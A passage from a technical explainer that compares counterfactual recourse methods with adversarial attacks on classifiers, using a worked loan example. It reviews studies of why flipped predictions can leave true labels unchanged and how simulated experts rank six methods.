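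DiCE measures distance as Wachter and colleagues had suggested, by adding up scaled absolute changes. Without the scaling, this is the L1 distance. If both features have the same scale, a one-unit change in either adds the same distance, but a unit of income adds 1 to the score and a unit of pets adds only 0.4. The smallest change that reaches a score of 0 is therefore to raise income alone, by 1.0. DiCE would go farther, because its loss reaches zero only at a score of 1. For a single counterfactual with λ₁ = 0.5, its best step is to raise income by 2.0.

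Actionable Recourse, which Ustun, Spangher and Liu introduced in 2019, works for linear models. The user lists the values that each feature may take, and an integer programming solver finds the permitted combination closest to the applicant's current values that the model accepts. The solver also proves that no closer combination exists. With L1 distance and income steps of 0.1, the recommended change is to raise her income by 1.0. If her income can't change and pets come in whole numbers, the answer is three pets. If neither feature can change, the solver proves that she has no recourse, whereas a failed gradient search doesn't show whether recourse exists.

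### Why SCFE and DeepFool agree

The equivalence between SCFE and DeepFool follows from a short calculation. Call the change δ. A linear score rises by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. The distance from the target afterwards is w·δ − m, so SCFE minimises:

(w·δ − m)² + λ · ‖δ‖²

Any part of δ at right angles to w adds distance without affecting the score. The best change therefore has the form t·w for some number t, and the expression becomes:

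(t·‖w‖² − m)² + λ · t² · ‖w‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t·(‖w‖² + λ) = m, and hence:

SCFE step = m / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

DeepFool's step is m/‖w‖² · w. For a target score of 0, the SCFE step differs only by the λ added to its denominator. As λ approaches 0, the SCFE step grows toward DeepFool's.

λ has to approach 0 without reaching it. At exactly 0, distance no longer counts, and every point on the boundary is equally good. "Get 2.5 pets" would then be as good an answer as (0.862, 0.345). A very small λ is enough to select the closest point.

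Pawelczyk and colleagues reach the same formula with matrices. They write the step as m times the inverse of (wwᵀ + λI), applied to w, where wwᵀ is the table of all products of two weights and I is the identity matrix. A standard identity for such inverses, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives:

(m/λ) · (1 − ‖w‖² / (λ + ‖w‖²)) · w = (m/λ) · (λ / (λ + ‖w‖²)) · w

The two λs cancel, which leaves m/(λ + ‖w‖²) · w as before.

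One preprint version of the proof loses the factor 1/λ at this point. The step would then be m·λ/(λ + ‖w‖²) · w, which equals DeepFool's at one particular value:

λ* = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1)

That version therefore reported a finite optimal λ. For the loan, its formula gives λ* = 1.16/0.16 = 7.25, but at that value the correct SCFE step is only (0.119, 0.048), about 14% of the way to the boundary. The formula also fails when ‖w‖² is 1 or less, because λ* is undefined or not positive. The published proof keeps the factor and has no finite optimum. The two methods are still equivalent, but only in the limit as λ goes to 0.

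For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the published proof gives a step of c·w and concludes that the attack matches SCFE if λ goes to 0 and c equals m/‖w‖². The formula c·w is correct only up to the decision boundary. With c = 2, it would move the applicant by (2, 0.8), to a score of 1.32, although a step of (0.862, 0.345) minimizes the attack's objective. The match is more general than the proof states, because every c of at least m/‖w‖² leads to the same point.

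An earlier version of the paper, *On the Connections Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), used a simpler argument that compares the formulas instead of the solutions. Carlini and Wagner's general recipe allows any loss that is 0 or less exactly when the model predicts the target class. Pawelczyk, Joshi and colleagues point out that the squared difference between the predicted and the desired label has this property. With this loss and c = 1/λ, the attack has the same objective as Wachter and colleagues' method. This is true of any model, not just a linear one. But Carlini and Wagner didn't recommend this version of the attack, and two searches with the same objective can still end at different points on a complicated model.

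### The choice of distance

The calculation depends on both methods using squared length. With other distances, the steps for the loan are quite different:

| What the method keeps small | Attack | Recourse method |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line length | DeepFool: (0.862, 0.345) | SCFE, λ near 0: (0.862, 0.345) |
| Sum of absolute changes | DeepFool adapted to L1: (1.0, 0) | Actionable Recourse with L1 cost: (1.0, 0) |
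| Largest single change | DeepFool adapted to L∞: (0.714, 0.714) | SCFE adapted to L∞, λ near 0: (0.714, 0.714) |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the formulas for the adapted attacks. PGD defines its allowed set by the largest change in any one feature, usually called L∞, so it moves in the same direction as the attack in the last row, but farther.

In the table, attacks and recourse methods reach the same point whenever they use the same distance, and two attacks that use different distances reach different points. DeepFool was built to fool image classifiers, but its L1 result would give an applicant short, readable advice about her income. The result of SCFE with squared length would require her to change every feature a little.

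This also limits what the proof shows about SCFE with the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their analysis could include the scaling, but they use squared length throughout. Switching to absolute changes matters more than the scaling. With an L1 distance and λ = 0.1, SCFE would move the applicant by (0.95, 0), and as λ goes to 0 the step approaches (1.0, 0) rather than DeepFool's usual result.

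Scaling can also change the recommendation. If the typical deviation of pets were more than 2.5 times that of income, raising the score through pets would take a smaller scaled change, and the method would recommend changing only pets. For example, with a deviation of 0.6 for income and 2 for pets, raising the score by one unit takes a scaled change of 1/0.6 = 1.67 in income but only 2.5/2 = 1.25 in pets.

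### What the bounds add

Nobody runs SCFE with λ at its limit, so Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the distance between its result and an attack's. For a linear model, we can compute this distance exactly, because both steps are multiples of w. At λ = 0.1, SCFE stops 0.074 short of the point DeepFool reaches.

The bound for the same case is 9.84, more than a hundred times as large. Pawelczyk and colleagues obtain it by multiplying the length of w by the norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This matrix stretches vectors at right angles to w by roughly m/λ, although neither method moves in those directions. As λ goes to 0, the bound grows without limit even though the two results converge.

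Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the bounds with actual distances on real data and found no violations. For logistic regression, whose score is linear, the proof already rules out violations as long as each search finds its exact solution, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked. For neural networks, they computed the bounds by treating the network as linear around each person. This approximation could have been too poor for the bounds to hold, so finding no violations is some evidence that it was adequate, though a loose bound is hard to violate.

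They also point out that the bounds are tighter for people whose score is already close to the target. The two methods' results are closer together for such people, but so are those of any two methods that make only small changes. If an applicant's score must rise by only 0.01, two very different recommendations can both lie within a few hundredths of her original data.

### Methods that search among realistic inputs

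The other pair of methods is designed to produce realistic results. C-CHVAE is a recourse method that Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2020. It uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained on real rows. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a row. C-CHVAE searches for the smallest change to the code that flips the prediction for the decoded row. Small changes to the code tend to produce rows that resemble the training data.

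The natural adversarial example (NAE) attack, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2018, works in much the same way. It uses a generator trained to produce realistic data and a second network, the inverter, that finds the generator's code for a given input. NAE then searches for the nearest code whose generated output the model classifies differently.

Suppose that in the bank's data the number of pets rises by 0.5 for each additional unit of income. A simple decoder might turn a code z into an income of z and (1 + z)/2 pets. The applicant's code is −1, and her score as a function of the code is 1.2z + 0.2, which reaches 0 at z = −0.167. Both methods would look for the smallest change to the code that brings the score to 0, and the resulting step in income and pets is (0.833, 0.417). The ratio between the two changes now comes from the data instead of the model's weights.

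Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent if both methods use the same generator and the same way of finding codes, and if C-CHVAE holds no features fixed. These conditions leave little that could differ between the objectives, and the proof rewrites the distance between the new code and the old one as the size of the change to the code, which is the same quantity.

Both searches are random and can return different points. NAE samples codes from a ring around the original code and moves on to a wider ring if none works. C-CHVAE samples from a ball and enlarges it as needed. Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the distance between the two results by L·(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the searches succeeded and L is the most that the decoder can magnify a distance. Each result lies within L times its radius of the starting point, so the two can't be farther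 apart than the sum of these two limits. The bound would hold for any two points found within those radii, by any method.

### How much the outputs overlap

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured similarity directly by running the methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, then searched for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. They rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and measured distance as the squared length of the change.

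The first experiments used artificial data with two features, so the results could be plotted. In the published paper, SCFE and DeepFool returned exactly the same points, and the Carlini–Wagner attack returned points close to them. In the 2021 version, which used different artificial data, SCFE matched Carlini–Wagner exactly and DeepFool only approximately. Such differences are expected from the formulas, since the distance between the methods' results depends on the settings λ and c.

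For the real datasets, Pawelczyk and colleagues counted how often a counterfactual and an adversarial example for the same person nearly matched. They counted a pair as a match if the root-mean-square difference per feature was below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. They present the match rates as bar charts without printed numbers. SCFE matched DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner more often than it matched NAE, and C-CHVAE matched NAE more often than it matched the other two attacks.

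A match doesn't guarantee that two people would receive the same advice. In a table with 20 columns, two results that differ in only one column, by a fifth of that feature's range, have a root mean square difference of 0.045, which counts as a match at the middle threshold.

The second measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It orders the features by how much each method changed them and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Pawelczyk and colleagues report these averages:

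| Data and model | SCFE and DeepFool | SCFE and Carlini–Wagner | C-CHVAE and NAE | C-CHVAE and DeepFool | SCFE and NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
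| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The first three columns compare methods within a family, either two that follow the model's gradient or two that search among latent codes, and the last two compare methods across families. On the COMPAS neural network, agreement with DeepFool is 0.97 for SCFE but only 0.65 for C-CHVAE. How a method searches therefore predicts its output better than whether it was designed for recourse or attack. The contrast is weakest for logistic regression on Adult, where even methods from different families agree at around 0.8.

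For logistic regression, the theory predicts a correlation of exactly 1 between SCFE and the two gradient attacks, because all three steps are multiples of w whatever the values of λ and c, and so rank the features in the same order. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured correlations between 0.88 and 0.95. They don't discuss the difference, but the optimiser may be partly responsible. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each feature, so at first it moves all features by similar amounts, much as PGD does. A search that stops as soon as the prediction flips may never correct this. The Carlini–Wagner attack also keeps every feature between 0 and 1, which the derivation ignores.

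To make the comparison between C-CHVAE and NAE consistent, Pawelczyk and colleagues replaced NAE's generator and inverter, which Zhao and colleagues had designed, with C-CHVAE's encoder and decoder. The near-perfect correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 therefore show that two ways of sampling codes from the same autoencoder lead to similar results, but not how similar the two methods would be as published.

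Rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes. "Raise your income by 1.0" and DeepFool's perturbation (0.862, 0.345) both change income more than pets, so their rank correlation is 1, although only the second changes pets.

### Fixed features and missing labels

In all these experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues let the recourse methods change every feature, including age and race on Adult and COMPAS, to make the comparison with the attacks fair. A bank or court that wants to give usable advice would hold such features fixed, and the recourse methods could then reach different points from the attacks. If pets can't change in the loan example, SCFE with λ near 0 raises income by 1.0, while an unrestricted DeepFool still raises income by 0.862 and pets by 0.345.

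Pawelczyk and colleagues reply that one can restrict which features change by computing the gradient only for the features that may change. The algebra is the same, with fewer weights. But the results match only if the attack respects the same restrictions, as some later attacks on tabular models do.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also never compared any output with a true label, which is a more serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether the advice was sound. They call a point an adversarial example if an attack produced it and a counterfactual if a recourse method did. The labels in their datasets would have been a poor guide to the truth in any case. The published paper describes the COMPAS task as predicting whether to release a defendant on bail, and the 2021 version describes it as predicting a risk score. Neither describes it as predicting whether the defendant reoffended. On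 German Credit, the two models were 71% and 72% accurate, while calling every customer a good risk would be 70% accurate.

In their conclusion, Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision-makers are "tricking their own models by issuing counterfactual explanations". The overlap between methods isn't enough to tell, because even DeepFool's output would be correct advice if the bank's model ignored pets.

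## Why a flipped prediction can leave the true label unchanged

The bank's model in the loan example gives weight to pets, so DeepFool's step of (0.862, 0.345) gets the applicant accepted with an income of −0.138, which is too low for her to be creditworthy. The search stops as soon as it reaches the model's decision boundary, which is in the wrong place. On real tables, a search can also end at a combination of values that hardly any past customer had, where nobody has checked the model's predictions against outcomes.

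### Accurate models with the wrong boundary

Leemann and colleagues don't expect any model to match the true labels everywhere, because training data never cover every kind of case and human experts may know of circumstances that aren't in the table.

A model can match the truth on past cases and still change its prediction when the true label stays the same. In the loan example, the two rules agree about everyone without pets. They disagree only about people whose income is below 0 but at least −0.4 times their number of pets, and the model wrongly accepts these people. Suppose incomes follow a standard normal distribution, 95% of applicants have no pets, and the other 5% have one. About 15.5% of the pet owners have an income between −0.4 and 0, so the model is wrong about 0.8% of all applicants.

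The counterfactuals DeepFool finds are adversarial for every applicant the model rejects, even though the model is 99.2% accurate. DeepFool's step always adds some pets, and anyone with pets on the model's boundary has an income below 0. The accuracy was measured on applicants as they applied, most of them without pets, but the search moves every rejected applicant to where the model and the true rule disagree.

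### How irrelevant features get their weight

Model designers can't specify beforehand exactly which columns matter, and Leemann and colleagues note that a model can pick up irrelevant ones. In a small sample, borrowers with pets may have repaid more often by chance, and the weight on pets should shrink as the bank collects more records. But owning a pet may also correlate with something that does affect repayment, such as a stable home, in which case more records would confirm the pattern. The bank could rightly use that pattern to predict how existing pet owners will behave, but it breaks down when applicants get pets because the bank told them to.

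In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns of this kind. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it stays useful under the worst small change an attacker could make. In one experiment, they perturbed training photographs so that a standard network would assign them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats.

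A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes and 95.3% for normal training. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a harder version, where the new label depended on the old one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of unaltered photographs.

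Ilyas and colleagues leave room for other causes, one of which is that an attack exploits a quirk of a single network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common this is. They attacked one network and checked how four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, responded to the altered images. Among successful attacks at the lowest strength they tried, 64% barely changed the other networks' output. At eight times that strength, 0.2% did. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations designed to leave the other networks unaffected, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so such attacks exploit no general pattern in the data.

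Both causes are plausible for a bank. If the model gave weight to pets by chance, a second model trained on different customers would probably not recommend them. If the weight reflects a real correlation, every accurate model trained on the bank's records might recommend pets, so agreement between models would not show that the advice is sound.

### Combinations that the data hardly contain

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe how a model that is accurate on its data can be unreliable at points very close to them. If the data hardly vary in some direction, they barely constrain the model's weights in that direction. The decision boundary can then tilt until it lies very close to the data, with almost no effect on accuracy.

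When a table has overlapping columns, a small change can flip a model's prediction without changing the true label. HELOC, for example, has one column for the number of credit inquiries in the last six months and another for the same count excluding the last seven days. The two are nearly equal for most people. Suppose a model standardises both columns and adds five times their difference to its score. This term is close to zero for almost everyone, so it hardly affects accuracy. But raising one standardised value by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the score, which is enough to flip the loan applicant's prediction. This change has a length of 0.14, compared with 0.93 for DeepFool's step in the loan example.

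Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, limits the tilt. With too little of it, linear classifiers overfitted the training data and became much easier to attack. A bank that penalises large weights is therefore less likely to have such a term in its model.

Errors can also occur among ordinary inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. A point's true label is the sphere it lies on. In 500 dimensions, one network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving points along their sphere, which kept the true label the same and made every candidate as typical as any other point. On the inner sphere, they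 found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, although the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A plausibility requirement would not have excluded any of these errors. It helps more when errors occur mostly among unusual inputs, as in the example with the two inquiry columns.

### Why the cheapest change tends to fall short

Leemann and colleagues note that many recourse methods and attacks stop right after crossing the model's decision boundary. The advice can then target the right feature but recommend too small a change, for instance if the model accepts an income slightly below what repayment requires.

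A search for the smallest change that flips the prediction favors changes for which the model's threshold is too low, so such errors don't cancel out even if the threshold is too high about as often. Suppose an applicant could become creditworthy in ten different ways, each requiring a change of 1.0. The model's prediction flips at 0.9 for five of them and at 1.1 for the others. These thresholds are right on average, but the search always picks one of the five at 0.9, which leaves her short of creditworthy. The more options the search has, the more likely it is to find one where the threshold is unusually low.

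### Why images suffer more than tables

For Freiesleben, the crucial question is how one optimisation problem can produce explanations for tables and errors for images. His answer starts with the number of pixels in an image, which makes the input space so large that the training images occupy only a tiny part of it. The model has to extrapolate nearly everywhere else, yet it must still assign every image to one of a few classes. Training images from different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different prediction is probably unlike any the model has seen, and the model probably misclassifies it.

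He gives several reasons why this happens less often with tables:

- Models for tables are often more robust and extrapolate better, partly because designers can build in background knowledge.
- Features such as income and debt depend on each other in simpler ways than pixels do.
- Distances that favour changing only a few features often leave those dependencies intact.
- Many recourse methods add constraints that keep the result close to real data.

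These are reasons to expect fewer errors, but Freiesleben does not measure how many remain. The argument about sparse changes is also doubtful where columns overlap. A method that changes as few features as possible may well alter only one of the two inquiry counts in HELOC, which breaks the dependency between them.

Researchers disagree about how much the number of dimensions explains adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that errors sit in pockets so small that random testing never finds them, but so densely spread that one lies near every image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many tiny changes to the inputs add up to a large shift in the model's score, which would make tables with few columns less vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows with the number of features, so the shift stays the same relative to the score. They enlarged handwritten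 digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them looked equally strong. However, enlarging a picture adds little new information, so this test can't settle what happens when a table gains columns that do add information.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a set of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so flipping its prediction meant turning the right half from black towards white, which also changed the true class. These images have 10,000 pixels, so having many dimensions is not enough on its own to make a flipped prediction wrong.

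The spheres provide better evidence that dimensions matter. Gilmer and colleagues prove that any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere has errors at an average distance of at most about:

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For a model with a 1% error rate, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.52 in 20. In experiments with 100 different training points in two dimensions, the paper's network made no errors. With the full training procedure, the paper's attack found no errors in any test below 100 dimensions.

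This means that errors can be far away in a table with 20 columns, but it doesn't guarantee that they are. The loan example has only two columns and still produces an error for every rejected applicant. Customers also aren't spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

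In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measure the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For small photographs described by 3,072 numbers, this set extends in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any image, so a small change is enough to move the image into it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions were harder to attack. The networks also differed in how they were trained, so this correlation doesn't prove that having fewer dimensions made them harder to attack.

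This explanation is hard to apply to loans. In the two-rule example, the applications the model accepts fill half the plane, and so do the truly creditworthy ones. Both sets are two-dimensional, and the model errs because its boundary is tilted.

Another recent explanation is that networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap. This is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task in which they could recompute the true class after every change. They counted an attack as successful only if the prediction changed and the true class didn't. The attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlap, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical directions. *Adversarial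 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) similarly concludes from three experiments that superposition is at least one cause. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary. The bank's model doesn't have it, because a linear model gives each column its own weight and has no internal features that could overlap.

Freiesleben doubts that better distance measures would prevent most errors on images, though he leaves the question open. Many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible distance measure would count them as close. He suspects, following Ilyas and colleagues, that the models haven't learned the robust concepts people use. For tables, too, a better distance measure can only select among the changes that flip the model's prediction, and can't correct the model's decision boundary.

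### The loan example with retries

If the changed application fails to convince the experts who make the final decision, the applicant can go further in the same direction. Leemann and colleagues represent this by making the total change 10% larger at each retry. After r retries, the application is:

x + 1.1ʳ · δ

where x is the original application and δ is the recommended change. After DeepFool's step, the first retry brings the applicant's income from −0.138 to −0.052, and the second to 0.043. She is now creditworthy, after a total change with a length of 1.12.

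PGD gives the change (1.2, 1.2) when no feature may move by more than 1.2. This direction is worse, because half of the total change is in pets. Yet her income rises to 0.2, so she is creditworthy without any retry. PGD succeeds because its step is longer, at 1.70 against 0.93 for DeepFool's original step. With a limit of 0.9, PGD would still flip the prediction but leave her income at −0.1. An attack can therefore produce better advice than a method that minimises the size of the change, simply because the attack overshoots, but the applicant then has to make a larger change.

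Suppose instead that the model gives income a weight of 0.4 and pets a weight of 1, while the true label still depends only on income. The applicant's score is then −0.4, and DeepFool's step is (0.138, 0.345), which leaves her income at −0.862. Each retry adds far more pets than income. Her income reaches 0 only after 21 retries, when she has 2.55 pets and the total change has a length of 2.75. Raising her income alone would have required a change of 1.0.

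Sparsity helps with the original weights but does harm with the new ones. In the original model, the smallest change by L1 distance raises only income, by 1.0, and makes her creditworthy at once. With the new weights, the smallest change adds 0.4 pets and nothing else. Retrying never makes her creditworthy, because her income stays the same. A short explanation is easier to understand, but if the model relies most on an irrelevant feature, the explanation is no more likely to involve a relevant one.

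### Measuring how much of a change is relevant

Leemann and colleagues propose a measure for the direction of a change, which they call NADV, for non-adversarialness. It divides the total absolute change in relevant features by the size of the whole change:

NADVₚ(δ) = (sum of |δᵢ| over the relevant features) / ‖δ‖ₚ

The size of a step is the sum of absolute changes for p = 1, the straight-line length for p = 2 and the largest single change for p = ∞. DeepFool's step in the original model scores 0.862/1.207 = 0.71 for p = 1 and 0.862/0.928 = 0.93 for p = 2. PGD's step scores 0.50 for p = 1 and 0.71 for p = 2. Both steps score 1 for p = ∞, because neither changes pets more than income.

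NADV is a share only when p = 1. If two relevant features change by equal amounts and nothing else changes, NADV₂ is 1.41. The measure also takes absolute values, so advice to lower income by 1.0 would score the same as advice to raise it by 1.0. It ignores the size of the change too, which is why PGD scores lower than DeepFool in an example where only PGD succeeds immediately. A high NADV means that retries are likely to succeed if the relevant features move in the right direction.

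### Costs that favour relevant features

A method can raise NADV by penalizing changes to doubtful features more heavily. Leemann and colleagues consider penalties of the form s₁δ₁² + s₂δ₂² + …, where δᵢ is the change to feature i and sᵢ is that feature's weight. For a linear model with estimated coefficients β̂, the counterfactual with the smallest penalty changes each feature i in proportion to β̂ᵢ/sᵢ. Doubling a feature's weight therefore halves its change relative to the others.

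Nobody knows for certain which features are relevant, so the theorem maximises the expected NADV, using a probability of relevance for each feature. It makes the following assumptions:

- The true outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise.
- Irrelevant features have a true coefficient of exactly 0, and relevant ones have a coefficient above some minimum size.
- The features are independent of each other and have an average of 0.

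Under these assumptions, an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero coefficient only through noise in the training data. The probability that a feature is relevant therefore rises with the size of its estimated coefficient, following an S-shaped curve.

The best cost weights depend on p. For p = 1, the expected NADV is an average of the probabilities, weighted by each feature's share of the change. It is highest when only the most probable feature changes, so that feature gets a cost weight of 1 and all others get an infinite one. For p = ∞, only the largest change counts in the denominator. The other features can change just as much without increasing the denominator, so all features should change by the same amount, which the cost weight |β̂ᵢ| achieves.

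For p = 2, the expected NADV is highest when the change to each feature is proportional to the probability that the feature is relevant. The cost weight that produces such changes is |β̂ᵢ| divided by that probability. Leemann and colleagues consider this a suitable compromise because it discourages changes to features of doubtful relevance without concentrating all the change on one feature.

Suppose the probability of relevance in the original model is 0.9 for income and 0.2 for pets. The cost weights for p = 2 are then 1/0.9 = 1.11 and 0.4/0.2 = 2. The step must be proportional to (0.9, 0.2), and each unit in that direction raises the score by 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.98. Closing the gap of 1 therefore takes 1/0.98 = 1.02 units, which gives a step of (0.918, 0.204). Her income is −0.082 after this step and 0.010 after one retry, so she needs one retry fewer than with DeepFool. The step's length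 is 0.94, barely more than DeepFool's 0.93.

The weights for p = ∞ do worse than no weights. They give the step (0.714, 0.714), and she needs four retries. Maximising NADV for this p is a poor guide to success because the measure doesn't penalise the extra pets.

The probabilities are more of a problem when the model relies mainly on pets. The theorem infers relevance from the model's coefficients, so with weights of 0.4 on income and 1 on pets the probabilities would be reversed, to 0.2 for income and 0.9 for pets. The table compares the results:

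| Cost function | Weights 1 and 0.4: step | Retries | Weights 0.4 and 1: step | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted squared length (DeepFool) | (0.862, 0.345) | 2 | (0.138, 0.345) | 21 |
| Optimal for p = 1 | (1.0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0.4) | Never succeeds |
| Optimal for p = 2 | (0.918, 0.204) | 1 | (0.082, 0.367) | 27 |
| Optimal for p = ∞ | (0.714, 0.714) | 4 | (0.286, 0.286) | 14 |

With the new weights, the costs for p = 2 increase the number of retries from 21 to 27 because they treat pets as the safer feature to change. Changing the features equally now works best, although it was the worst choice for the original model.

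The theorem accounts for such mistakes only when they come from sampling noise. But suppose pets correlate with repayment because pet owners more often have stable homes, and the table has no column for housing. The coefficient on pets will then remain however much data is added, and as the estimate becomes more precise, a correct calculation will classify pets as relevant with near certainty. Leemann and colleagues also tested their cost functions on real tables, but they had to choose the relevant features themselves. If the bank knew why pet owners repay, a causal definition of relevance would exclude pets, however strong the correlation.

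## Experiments with simulated experts

Tables of past cases don't include true labels for counterfactuals, so Leemann and colleagues built a second classifier to simulate human experts and supply them. They used it to compare three recourse methods with three attacks, then changed the cost function and the model to see which choices made recourse less adversarial.

### How the simulated experts decide

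For each of four datasets, Leemann and colleagues reserved part of the training data for the experts. To judge an application, the expert classifier finds the five most similar cases in the reserved data and takes a majority vote of their labels. It measures similarity only on the features that the experiment treats as relevant:

| Dataset | Features the experts use | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|
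| Law School Admission | Undergraduate grade average and a column called first_pf | 2 of 4 |
| German Credit | Account status, credit history, length of employment, housing, number of credits | 5 of 19 |
| HELOC | Recent credit inquiries, recently opened accounts, accounts with balances, past late payments | 9 of 22 |
| COMPAS | Age, number of prior offences, reoffending within two years | 3 of 5 |

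The experts then label the rest of the training data, and the model learns from these labels instead of the recorded outcomes. The model uses all the features, including those the experts ignore. In the main comparison, it is a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 units each.

Suppose the experts in the loan example compare applicants only on income and have records of nine customers. Those with incomes of −1.5, −1.1, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.2 defaulted, while those with incomes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 repaid. DeepFool's step moves the applicant to an income of −0.138. Her five nearest neighbours there are the customers at −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, three of whom defaulted, so the majority vote goes against her and the advice is adversarial. If the customer at −0.4 had repaid, the majority would favour her and the same advice would be non-adversarial. Near the experts' decision boundary,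 the simulated truth can therefore depend on one past customer's outcome.

The nearest-neighbour classifier votes without seeing the model's score, so it can't simply defer to the model as an overworked panel might.

Unlike real experts, the simulated ones use no information beyond the columns given to the model. An irrelevant column therefore can't be a proxy for an unrecorded cause, as owning a pet might be for having a stable home, and a flexible model with enough data would learn to ignore it. The experiments can reveal errors that come from limited data or a poor fit, but not errors that would remain even if the bank collected more records.

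### The ranking of the six methods

Leemann and colleagues ran SCFE, DiCE, Actionable Recourse, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and PGD on the neural networks. They measured the share of results that were non-adversarial with the original change and after each of up to five retries. Each retry makes the change 10% larger, so after five retries it is 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61 times its original length.

The paper plots these shares as curves without giving percentages in the text, so its findings are mainly rankings. DiCE and PGD usually had the highest shares. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool often did better than SCFE, even though they are attacks and SCFE is a recourse method. The attacks usually made larger changes, while SCFE and Actionable Recourse usually made the smallest.

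Leemann and colleagues conclude that attacks don't reliably produce adversarial examples on tabular data and could serve as recourse methods. The results support the first conclusion, at least when the simulated experts define the truth. They are weaker evidence that an attack finds a better direction than a recourse method, because the changes differ in length. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that non-adversarial recourse requires larger changes, and suggest that standard recourse methods may be too sensitive to the size of the change.

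### Distance or direction

Each method ran with one fixed group of settings. Applying these settings to the two-rule loan example produces much the same ranking:

| Method and setting | Change in (income, pets) | Length | Retries until creditworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, original loss, one counterfactual | (2.0, 0) | 2.00 | 0 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.41 | 0 |
| DeepFool, 2% overshoot | (0.879, 0.352) | 0.95 | 2 |
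| Carlini–Wagner, c = 1 | (0.862, 0.345) | 0.93 | 2 |
| SCFE, λ = 0.1, target score 0 | (0.794, 0.317) | 0.86 | 3 |

SCFE, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool move the input in the same direction, so SCFE comes last only because it stops earliest. Leemann and colleagues turned off its search for a suitable λ, so in this example it stops before reaching the model's own decision boundary and needs one retry just to flip the prediction.

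PGD again compensates for a poor direction by taking a long step. If every method made a change of length 1.1, the other four would make her creditworthy, but PGD would leave her income at −0.22.

The neural networks in the experiments aren't linear, so this calculation doesn't prove that distance explains the published ranking. Still, the differences in length could be much greater on the real tables. PGD's limit of ε = 2 never applied, because ten steps of 0.1 can move a feature by at most 1.0. If PGD moved all 22 features of HELOC by that much, its change would be 4.7 long. DeepFool stops just past the model's boundary, and five retries lengthen its change by only 61%. Where PGD's change was more than 1.61 times as long as DeepFool's original change, the experiment never tested the two at the same distance.

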